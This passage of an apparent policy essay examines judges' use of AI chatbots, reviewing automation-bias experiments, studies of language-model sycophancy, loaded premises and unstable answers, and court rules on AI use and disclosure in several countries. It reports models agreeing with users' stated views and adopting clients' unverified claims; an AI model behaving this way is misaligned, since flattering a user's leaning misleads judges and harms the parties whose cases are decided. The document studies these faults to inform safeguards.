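Warnings had even less effect in a task that resembles a judge's. Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* describes an experiment with 878 Americans who had jury experience. They were given a machine's predictions, along with the warnings that Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires for such tools, and decided on bail in fifty real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Strong graphical warnings, combined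 with feedback and rewards for accuracy, made people follow the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

The results may reflect a difference between the tasks: a student warned about the tissue labels could look at the cells again, while someone warned about a prediction of reoffending had no way to check whether it was right. The second warning could therefore only change how much people trusted the predictions in general. If so, a notice that chatbots invent cases should help a judge check citations but do little to help one decide whether to grant bail.

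### Explanations, training and forced checks

Explaining an AI's advice has helped people less than hoped. *AI Consilium* summarizes a randomized study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the harm. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis that found explanations did not significantly affect the performance of people working with AI. Chatbots already give reasons by default, so courts can't expect much benefit from asking for them.

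In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because people can compare a wrong instruction with the gauges, but nothing prompts them to look when the machine gives no alert. Similarly, a trained judge might look up every case in a chatbot's draft and still not learn what the draft left out. Training can also expose people to more errors, as it probably did in Pakistan, where trained judges used the tool far more.

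In the same experiment, two-person crews made just as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. Judge Wingate's rule that a second clerk must review every draft independently may work better, but a second reader who starts from the same draft could easily miss the same errors.

Forced verification makes people inspect the evidence before they can go on. The citation ratings in Chanda and colleagues' study were one such check, and they helped insofar as an unsupported answer made nearly all the physicians wary. They did not help those who misread a citation as supportive, and their overall effect is unknown because every physician had to complete them. A court could go further and require judges to copy out the sentence of a ruling that supports the point. This might catch a real case cited for the wrong thing, but it would not reveal a relevant case that the chatbot left out.

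Judges also sign their decisions, and earlier research suggested that such accountability might reduce automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may simply have been more likely to report that feeling. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A judge who sincerely states that she checked a chatbot's answer against the file could be making the same mistake.

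## Tests of whether the chatbot's answer follows the question

In most experiments on human deference, researchers planted the wrong advice. A judge who uses a chatbot can also cause wrong advice herself by how she words her question. Researchers have tested language models for four faults of this kind, changing something different in each test.

| Fault | What the tester changes | What a sound model would do |
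|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The opinion the asker states | Give the same answer |
| Accepting a loaded premise | A false or unproven assumption in the question | Point out the assumption |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant facts | A detail the law ignores, such as a name | Give the same answer |
| Instability | Nothing | Give the same answer |

Accepting a premise and reacting to irrelevant facts are both framing effects. The four problems should be kept separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, asking a question ten times can reveal instability, but it wouldn't reveal that a chatbot always agrees with the judge, because the chatbot would agree all ten times.

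### How training can reward agreement

In post-training, developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), the founding study of how this training affects a chatbot's agreement with users, found that five assistants of the time were consistently sycophantic. It also found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

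A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Reward models usually treat a comparison between answers A and B, with rewards r_A and r_B, as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, agreement adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward. Training raises the reward but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, with β setting the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 88% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and accuracy also raises the reward. The added reward for agreement matters most when raters can't tell which answer is right, as on a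 difficult point of law.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, followed four openly published models through their training. Post-training made all four more likely to agree with a preference the user had stated. The sharpest rise came in OLMo 3.1 32B, when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. A stated preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before that stage and by 42 after it. This fits Sharma and colleagues' explanation, although developers can take judgements of which answer is better from other models as well as from people.

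### Agreement with a stated opinion

Parikh's main test covered 106 models, including releases from autumn 2026, and 20 everyday choices such as naming a cat or accepting a job. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", the models answered yes 24 percentage points more often on average than when the user stated no preference. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Newer models agree less often when asked one kind of leading question, but the effect depends on the wording. In five of six model families, the newest releases agreed less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally, while the oldest agreed at least as often. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than usual when the question ended in "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the choice. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" increased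 agreement in 103 models. A model might therefore disagree with a judge who writes "bail should be refused, right?" but agree if she says she is inclined to refuse it.

Parikh forced the models to answer yes or no, and both options were always defensible, so agreeing was never a mistake. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested incorrect beliefs. When a user stated one without arguing for it, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, and the least compliant model agreed 46.6% of the time. Agreement differed by less than five points between users who presented themselves as beginners and those who presented themselves as advanced, so a judge probably can't get franker answers by mentioning her expertise.

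Models also give more lenient answers when they reply to the person being judged. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on posts in which people ask an online forum whether they behaved badly. Each model evaluated every post independently and also replied to its author. All seven were significantly more likely to clear an author they had independently found at fault than to fault one they had independently cleared.

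A chatbot's reply may not show that the user's opinion influenced it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food. The assistant answered no in 14 of 15 runs when the question was neutral, but yes in four of five when the user added that they thought it was wrong. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. They also note that there is often no visible reasoning that would reveal the opinion's influence. A judge who studied such an answer might find only arguments about the case.

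### Loaded premises in legal questions

The closest legal test of sycophancy concerns clients rather than judges. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is based on 461 Chinese and US court decisions. Legal experts wrote two versions of the facts of each case, one as a party believed them and one as the court found them. A language model then played the lawyer and could question a simulated client for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo.

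The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It picked up 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions that experts considered necessary. Zhang and colleagues report that models turned clients' unverified stories into legal analysis in the clients' favour. In one example, a model adopted the client's legal theory, asked questions that could only confirm it, and put the unsupported conclusion in the memo. A lawyer is supposed to take the client's side without believing everything the client says, but taking a side and believing unverified claims are both harder to excuse in a judge's assistant. Other language models did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

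*IslamicLegalBench* (2026), which tests models on Islamic law, describes a similar pattern as a dominant error, in which models accept a factually wrong premise and build a plausible argument on it.

Premises in a judge's question may be harder to catch because they are often unproven rather than false. A chatbot could not have determined from legal knowledge alone that the cruelty in Justice Chitkara's bail question was still unproven. It could only have stated that its answer depended on that assumption.

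### Details the law should ignore

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models versions of short cases that differed in one detail, then averaged ten valid answers for most versions. In an employment discrimination case, every model awarded more against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one. ChatGPT 5 Instant's average award rose from $12.5 million to $24.8 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $24.3 million to $74.5 million. In the human research Liu used for comparison, awards against prestigious companies were three times as high as those against ordinary ones, about the same as Gemini's ratio and higher than the other models'.

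A firm's prestige may be relevant to compensation, however, because a prestigious firm may pay higher salaries, so its employees may lose more through discrimination. Gemini's awards for this case also varied between runs, from $20 million to $325 million, which is harder to defend.

In another of Liu's cases, whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State changed the models' likelihood of a death sentence by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 points in research on people. The models were more biased than people in a test of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see victims as more moral. They rated a student's character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, while people's ratings rose by 0.5.

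Liu also found that models did not rate a sexual assault victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy. This result is weaker than it seems because only the two ChatGPT versions gave usable answers both with and without the earlier consent. Both gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time, so the scale could have hidden a small difference.

*Gender Bias in LLMs*, a Czech study (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026), asked four models how to divide children's time between divorcing parents, to test whether the parents' names affected the answer. One parent had a problem such as heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other, and the researchers ran each combination 20 times. The table shows the average share of parenting time the models gave to a parent who was violent towards the other.

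| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | 29% | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2% | 15% | 22% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 34% | 41% | 40% |

The unnamed version is essential for isolating the effect of the names, because Eve also earned less than Adam and had taken parental leave. Llama favoured Eve over Adam by six points, but it favoured Parent2 over Parent1 by about the same amount, so the names seem to have made no difference. In Claude Haiku, however, the name Eve appears to have more than doubled a violent parent's share.

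The Claude result may simply reflect a mix-up between the two parents' shares. Eve's 68% share is close to the 70% that would be left for Adam if she had received 30%, as Parent2 did. The model may sometimes have reported the other parent's share, or the researchers' program may have read the two numbers in the wrong order. This is hard to check because the program generally did not keep the full text of successful answers. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests.

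An irrelevant number can also change a criminal sentence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted the loaded-dice experiment on German legal professionals for a model called Jev. One added line gave the total of two dice before a shoplifting case, and the average sentence implied by Jev's answers changed with the total. Yet Jev had made no mistakes on nine trick questions with tempting wrong answers, each run 500 times. In research on other models reviewed in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), some larger models and reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) were less prone to anchoring, but some stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the number.

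### Different answers to the same legal question

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had a model summarize 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each summary had three paragraphs on the facts and one on each side's arguments. They then asked each of three models 20 times which side should win, using the same text each time and the settings that should produce the least random variation. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

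Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did not allow the same settings, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument, so a judge would have read a competent argument for whichever answer she got.

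These models date from 2024, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases on which judges had disagreed, so the rates don't apply to routine questions or current models. Their comparison between models may stay relevant longer. Any two of the three models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, but each agreed with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time. One explanation they offer is that the five-paragraph summary of each case favored one side. If so, a judge who summarizes a file before asking for advice could push every chatbot she consults towards the same answer.

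In close cases, the chatbot's answer can also depend on which model a judge uses and what role she gives it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds in 500 deliberately contestable cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. All the answers agreed in only three cases.

### Models that followed the law more closely than judges

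The best evidence in the chatbots' favour comes from rerunning two experiments that other researchers had conducted on US federal judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated one with GPT-4o. In the original experiment, 31 judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous, though the defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant to the appeal.

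GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. It followed precedent significantly, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did.

The result holds up less well across other models. Posner and Saran had given GPT-4o summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because of its length limit. They later ran four models on the full text at two settings each, and the defendant's character made a difference in four of the eight tests, once in the reverse direction. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed subtle cues about the defendant, but they also say those cues were in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which GPT-4o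 received in full.

In the other experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car accident dispute that 61 judges had decided. The question was whether to apply Kansas law, which limited compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no limit. A Wyoming judge had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota judge had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both parties lived.

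GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Making one party a paramedic and the other a drug dealer had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. GPT-5's result shows that a newer model can reach the same outcome on a legal question every time, at least when one answer is clearly correct under the materials it receives.

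The gap between GPT-5 and the judges depends heavily on the South Dakota version. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges were right, compared with only 22 of 48 under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran doubt that every judge marked wrong under that standard was wrong, because it leaves room for judgment. Some judges may also have considered the limit on compensation unjust. But 14 of the 26 judges marked wrong in the South Dakota version made a clear mistake that GPT-5 did not. They relied on where the parties lived after one of them had moved, although the law requires using where they lived at the time of the accident.

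These results are strong evidence that language models don't simply side with whoever sounds most deserving. On this task, the newest models applied legal rules more consistently than experienced judges who had 50 minutes to decide. But all 200 runs concern variations of one accident, so they don't establish an error rate for legal questions in general.

### Why a full case file is different from a leading question

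In both experiments, the sympathetic facts described a party, and the person asking the question expressed no view. GPT-5 received findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the authorities they cited, and had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska. A model can ignore a party's misfortunes and still defer to its user, because training on human approval rewards pleasing the user.

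A judge may also ask a leading question without giving the chatbot the material that would contradict it. For example, the judge might type only that an attack was cruel and ask about bail, without including the defence memorandum in which the accused claims self-defence. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 hard legal questions from three countries to compare models that heard one advocate with models that heard two opposing ones. They report that the presence of an opponent changes how persuadable a model appears. A model that performs well with both sides' arguments therefore may not do so with only one side's.

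Posner and Saran's attempts to change GPT-4o's behaviour show how much its answer can depend on the question when the case file stays the same. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case, whatever the precedent. When they asked it to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been correct, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. According to the paper, GPT-4o was more likely to approve the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges tended to do the opposite.

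Researchers could easily test whether GPT-5's answer shifts toward the judge's stated leaning. They could rerun the car accident case with one added sentence in which the judge says she is inclined to apply Nebraska law, and again with Kansas. Running each of the eight versions 25 times under each leaning would take 400 runs. GPT-5 might well pass, since the authorities largely settle the answer. A close bail decision would be a harder test because the model could change its conclusion without misstating any law.

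### One bail question asked three ways

Suppose a 24-year-old man is charged with stabbing someone in a street fight. He has a job and no convictions, but he missed a court date two years ago. A witness says he kept attacking after the victim fell, and he says he acted in self-defence. The law allows the judge to refuse bail only if he is likely to flee or endanger someone. The judge gives a chatbot these facts in three separate conversations and changes only the question. The answers below are invented for illustration.

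| Question | Answer | Facts the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Should the court grant or refuse bail? | Refuse, narrowly. The missed court date and the witness's account outweigh his job and clean record. | His claim of self-defence |
| Given the cruelty of this attack, should the court refuse bail? | Refuse. Such brutality shows that he is dangerous. | His claim of self-defence, job and clean record |
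| Given that he can be released safely, should the court grant bail? | Grant it, with weekly reporting to the police. | The missed court date and the witness's account |

If the judge had asked only the second question, the answer would have seemed sound. The wording's effect is the difference between two probabilities:

framing effect = P(refuse | cruelty assumed) − P(refuse | neutral question)

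One answer is a single draw from the first of these and contains no information about the second. Reading it more carefully can't show her how the chatbot would have answered a question she did not ask. She might notice that the chatbot had treated the cruelty as established, but probably not if she already believed it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list confirmation bias among the weaknesses found in experiments on jurors and professional judges.

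With all three answers, she knows that none of them settles the matter. But she can't yet attribute the differences to the wording, because the chatbot may give different answers to the same question. If it recommends refusal 60% of the time under every wording, two single answers will differ 48% of the time. Matching answers don't prove that the wording has no effect, either. If the word "cruelty" raises the rate of refusal from 60% to 90%, the answers to the neutral and loaded questions will still both recommend refusal 54% of the time.

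Suppose she asks each question ten times and gets six refusals when the question is neutral, nine when it assumes cruelty and two when it assumes safe release. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between nine and two (p ≈ 0.006), so the wording almost certainly matters. The gap between six and nine could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.30), so she would not know how far the word "cruelty" had moved the answer from neutral.

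The change would not necessarily be a fault, because proven cruelty could be a good reason to think the man dangerous. A careful chatbot would make its answer conditional on the witness being right, while one that had merely accepted the premise would leave out the dispute. The judge can't decide bail from this comparison, and the neutral answer isn't correct just because she asked neutrally. The comparison is most useful for the last column of the table, because she can check each omitted fact against the file.

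### Asking both ways, repeating and showing the prompts

Asking both ways means giving the chatbot the same facts in two questions that lean opposite ways. This avoids having to write a neutral question, which is harder than it sounds. In Parikh's study, three reasonable neutral wordings produced yes answers 31%, 48% and 71% of the time.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could help. Take again a judge whose odds of being right on a yes-or-no legal point are 4 to 1. Half the time, the chatbot follows the leaning she states. Otherwise its answer is unaffected by that leaning, right 80% of the time, and independent of her own view. If she asks one leading question and the chatbot agrees, the odds that she is right rise only to 6 to 1, or 86%. If she asks once under each leaning and both answers match her actual view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the two answers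 conflict, she learns that the chatbot is following her stated leaning and can disregard it. The gain would be smaller if the chatbot tended to make the same mistakes as she does.

She would need to start a new conversation each time. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, in three models, opinions expressed over several rounds produced more sycophancy than a single opinion, even on questions the models could otherwise answer correctly. Leaving out her own leaning would also help, but she can only leave out assumptions she notices. Asking both ways has the same weakness. If she calls the attack cruel in both questions, or omits the claim of self-defence from both, the two answers can agree and still be wrong.

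A judge who repeats a question, as Judge Newsom did, needs more than two or three runs to detect unstable answers reliably. If a chatbot favours one side 70% of the time, three answers will all agree 37% of the time, but ten will all agree only about 3% of the time. Even many runs can't expose a consistent error. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 applied the wrong state's law every time the Wyoming rule governed, so a judge who repeated the question would have become more confident in a wrong answer. Posner and Saran suggest that the model always favoured the state where both parties lived, whatever the rule said.

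Both checks also take time. A judge with thousands of open cases can't realistically ask three wordings ten times each and read all 30 answers. An AI assistant built for courts could run the variations automatically and show how often the outcome changed, though someone would still have to decide which assumptions to vary.

Showing the prompts to the parties could catch what the judge missed. The defence lawyer in the bail example would object to "the cruelty of this attack" and point out that the judge never told the chatbot about self-defence. None of the studies above tested this remedy, so the argument for it rests on the parties knowing the facts and having a motive to check the prompts. It would work less well for an accused person without a lawyer. The parties would also need to see every prompt, including those whose answers the judge rejected.

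If the parties see the prompt before the decision, they can easily correct it, and the judge can ask again or decide without the chatbot. If they first see it in the ruling, the accused may already be in jail, and his lawyer has to persuade a reviewing court that the wording made a difference.

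## The rules courts have adopted on use and disclosure

Since December 2024, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) has required Colombian judges who use generative AI on the substance of a case to disclose their prompts. The Constitutional Court requested these guidelines when it reviewed Padilla's ruling. Few courts require as much disclosure. Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, and judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe how they prepared one. Lawyers often face stricter duties than judges, with penalties for breaking them.

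### Colombia's duty to disclose prompts

Article 10 of the Colombian agreement requires the judge to name the tool, the model and the company, give the date, explain the purpose and include the prompts. The judge must also mark any text copied from the chatbot with quotation marks, italics or something similar. All this goes into the case file or the decision, where a footnote or annex is enough. The stated aim is to tell the parties about the AI use and give them a real chance to contest it.

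The agreement does not require disclosure before the decision, so the defence lawyer in the street-fight example might first see the words "given the cruelty of this attack" in the order refusing bail. The judge has to mark only the chatbot output she reproduces, so if she accepted the answer but wrote the order in her own words, he would see her question but not the answer.

The agreement is less clear about which questions judges may ask. Under Article 8, they are not to use AI to weigh evidence, examine facts, make value judgments or solve legal problems. But Article 4 allows them to simulate "decision scenarios" for a specific case and to get help with tasks that affect their reasons, as long as they take special care over transparency, responsibility and privacy. A judge could therefore defend asking a chatbot whether to refuse bail as a simulation, while a critic could object that she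 was using it to solve a legal problem.

Padilla's ruling would probably have failed this test. He printed his questions and the answers, which is most of what article 10 requires, but one of his questions was whether courts should grant an action like the one before him. The Constitutional Court found that he had not fully respected the principles of transparency and responsibility (Herrera 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*).

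### Brazil's internal log

In Brazil, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025) lets judges use language models as aids, preferably through accounts their court provides and monitors. A judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI decides whether to say so in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

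This could be a good compromise, because it leaves a record without exposing the judge's thinking to the parties. But the resolution does not require the log to include prompts, and it even requires the systems that courts buy to offer the option of deleting the prompt history or not storing it. That option protects confidential data, but an auditor might learn that a judge used AI on a bail order and have no way to know that she had called the attack cruel in her prompt.

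The automatic log also works only when the judge uses the court's system. If her court offers no suitable tool, she may take out a private subscription, provided she completes training. She must anonymise or otherwise protect any secret case material before entering it. She must also tell her court about her use, so in practice the record depends on her own report.

The resolution's limits on use are more specific than Colombia's. It prohibits basing judicial decisions on systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime, which seems to rule out a score like COMPAS. It classifies two tasks as high-risk, weighing evidence and deciding how the law applies to particular facts, and judges may not use private or external chatbots for either. A Brazilian judge therefore could not ask ChatGPT the street-fight bail question.

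Brazil's and Colombia's rules differ most on summaries. Brazil classes summarising documents as low-risk if a person supervises, while Colombia says summaries of facts and testimony need special care. Colombia's classification is better supported, since an accurate summary that leaves out one piece of evidence can reverse the result of a close case.

### Kerala's ban and its records

The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, adopted a much stricter policy for the state's district courts on July 19, 2025. Judges there may not use AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgement under any circumstances", according to Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025). Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* reports that the policy bars tools like ChatGPT and DeepSeek and allows only those that the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved.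 The policy also covers interns, personal devices and legal databases with AI features.

Courts must keep a detailed audit of every use of AI, including the tool and the human check that followed. This is the only one of these rules that requires a record of the check. A judge might write that she opened each cited ruling and read the relevant page, which a reviewing court could test, but she might also write only "verified", which would give that court no more information than her signature.

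Breaching Kerala's ban may lead to disciplinary action. That helps enforce the ban, but it also discourages accurate records, because a judge who had asked ChatGPT to draft an order would have to document her own misconduct. Kerala's records will therefore probably cover permitted uses better than forbidden ones. The ban Judge Neals imposed on his chambers had the same weakness.

The Gujarat High Court in India also restricts the use of AI. TaxGuru's *Gujarat HC issues policy on use of AI* reports that the court's policy permits AI only for sharing out work among judges and for researching case law and legal principles. The Vijayawada judge got her four invented citations while using AI for research, so this limit alone would not have prevented them.

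### Guidance without a duty to disclose

Judges in England and Wales have advice rather than a detailed procedure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and does not recommend AI for legal research or analysis. It also says judges "are not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. McNall went further than this guidance requires when he disclosed his AI summaries in the tax tribunal.

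The guidance says "Judges must always read the underlying documents," which is more useful than most disclosure rules. A judge who reads them may notice what a summary left out, which checking citations would not reveal. But the guidance does not require judges to record that they read the documents, and a judge with too many cases has an obvious reason not to.

Its advice on research is more mixed. It describes public chatbots as perhaps most useful for "non-definitive confirmation" of something the judge would already recognise as correct. This is a sensible guard against hallucination, because a judge is likely to notice an invented rule in an area she knows well. But it does little to prevent sycophancy from misleading her, since a chatbot that follows her leaning will also confirm her mistakes.

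The Irish guidelines of November 2025 similarly accept public AI tools for speeches and routine tasks but do not recommend them for core judicial work, such as legal analysis or research that a judge cannot verify independently, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Guidelines set out AI ‘red flags’ for judges* (2025).

In the United States, the rules depend on the court. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of that name, contrasts Brazil's central control with a fragmented American system. Ferrari is a Brazilian judge who served on the working group behind her country's rules, so she knows them well but is not neutral. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, similarly says in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the federal courts operate "on an ad hoc basis" with 94 separate IT departments.

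The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they verify the output and consider whether to disclose AI use, and it encourages each court to write its own policy.

California's rule 10.430, adopted the same month, requires every state court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use. The rule covers judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role, and a separate standard offers recommendations for adjudicative work. The policies must require disclosure when a work given to the public consists entirely of AI output. Even if that requirement applied to rulings, a judge could avoid disclosure by writing one paragraph herself.

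New York's court system announced an interim policy in October 2025. It limits judges and staff to approved AI products and requires training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025).

International guidelines matter mainly through national rules like these. UNESCO (2024) invited judges, lawyers and the public to comment on non-binding draft guidelines for courts. Colombia's council says it used UNESCO's advice and feedback when it wrote its agreement.

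| Rule for judges | Main limits on use | Disclosure to the parties | Record | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2024 | No weighing evidence or solving legal problems with AI; avoid free chatbots | Required, in the file or decision | Tool, model, company, date, purpose, prompts, copied text | The judge; an IT unit follows general trends | None stated |
| Brazil, 2025 | No crime prediction from personal traits; no high-risk tasks on private tools | Judge's choice | Automatic log that the judge used AI | The judge; a national committee can order audits | Monitoring without discipline; possible referral |
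| Kerala, 2025 | No findings or orders; approved tools only | None reported | Tool and human check | Each court keeps an audit | Possible discipline |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Research and analysis not recommended | Not generally required | None required | The judge | None stated |
| Ireland, 2025 | Public tools not recommended for core judicial work | None reported | None reported | The judge | None reported |
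| US federal courts, 2025 | Caution against delegating core functions | Judges should consider it | Left to each court | The judge | Left to each court |
| California, 2025 | Rule 10.430 leaves out judging itself | Only for works made entirely by AI | Left to each court | Each court | Left to each court |

Nearly all of these rules rely on the judge to check the output, and the Colombian text is unusually thorough about what to check. Its checks are whether the results are true, relevant and sufficient, and the check for sufficiency should cover omissions. But the Colombian, Brazilian and English texts do not direct judges to write down a provisional view before they consult a chatbot, although that is the remedy with the best experimental support.

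### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the people who use them. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from published rulings, fall outside this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few court rules mention. Awareness may not be enough, since training about the bias did not reduce omission errors in the flight experiments.

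Other articles require organisations that use such systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. These rules could give an Irish litigant a clearer right to know when a court uses a purpose-built AI assistant than Ireland's own guidelines for judges do. A general-purpose chatbot that a judge opens on her own account is harder to classify, because classification depends on a system's intended purpose and the chatbot's maker did not design it for courts.

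In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) expects the EU AI Act's high-risk classification to slow the spread of judicial AI in Europe. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### Stricter duties for lawyers

Courts have been quicker to regulate the people who appear before them than to regulate judges. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted their filings with generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text against conventional legal sources. Federal courts in California and Pennsylvania have issued similar orders, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

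On November 30, 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel of Illinois went further and banned lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI during arguments or trials in her court. At a hearing that month, Tom Applewhite, a lawyer in an employment case, had read answers to nearly all her questions from his phone. She saw "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the answers were accurate or served his client (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). Applewhite said he had used AI responsibly. Rosenstengel did not sanction him (Davis, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, 2026).

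Rosenstengel's objection would apply equally to a judge who copied a chatbot's reasoning into an order without pausing over it. But a ban on judges using chatbots would be harder to enforce than the courtroom ban, because a lawyer can't see what a judge types in chambers, whereas Rosenstengel could see Applewhite looking at his phone.

The difference in penalties is clearest in Ireland. Since September 1, 2026, a party who breaks the High Court's or Court of Appeal's directions on AI may have to pay costs or even lose the right to pursue the claim. The court may also refer a lawyer to a professional regulator, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Courts' guidance on GenAI use takes effect* (2026). Press accounts of the guidelines for Irish judges mention no comparable penalties.

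The gap is narrower for disclosure. Browne Jacobson's *Irish High Court issues practice direction on use of GenAI* explains that the direction does not make parties disclose every use of AI, but witnesses must declare that AI did not generate the substance of their statements, and experts must describe any use they made of it. In England and Wales, lawyers who use AI responsibly normally don't have to disclose it either. But an English judge who suspects that an unrepresented litigant used a chatbot may ask about it and about any checks for accuracy, and the guidance gives the litigant no matching right to question the judge.

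The same guidance lists signs of AI use for judges to look for in other people's documents, including unfamiliar citations, persuasive prose with obvious errors and a prompt left in the text by accident. A leftover line from a chatbot also revealed Richeri's use of AI in Argentina.

There are reasons to treat lawyers and judges differently. Lawyers are paid to win and may be tempted to cite whatever helps, while judges must explain their decisions and can be reversed on appeal. Outside penalties for how a judge prepares a ruling could also be used to pressure judges. When a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing about judges' use of AI, the British justice minister Sarah Sackman cited judicial independence and replied that the judiciary sets its own policies (Sackman, 2025, *Courts*).

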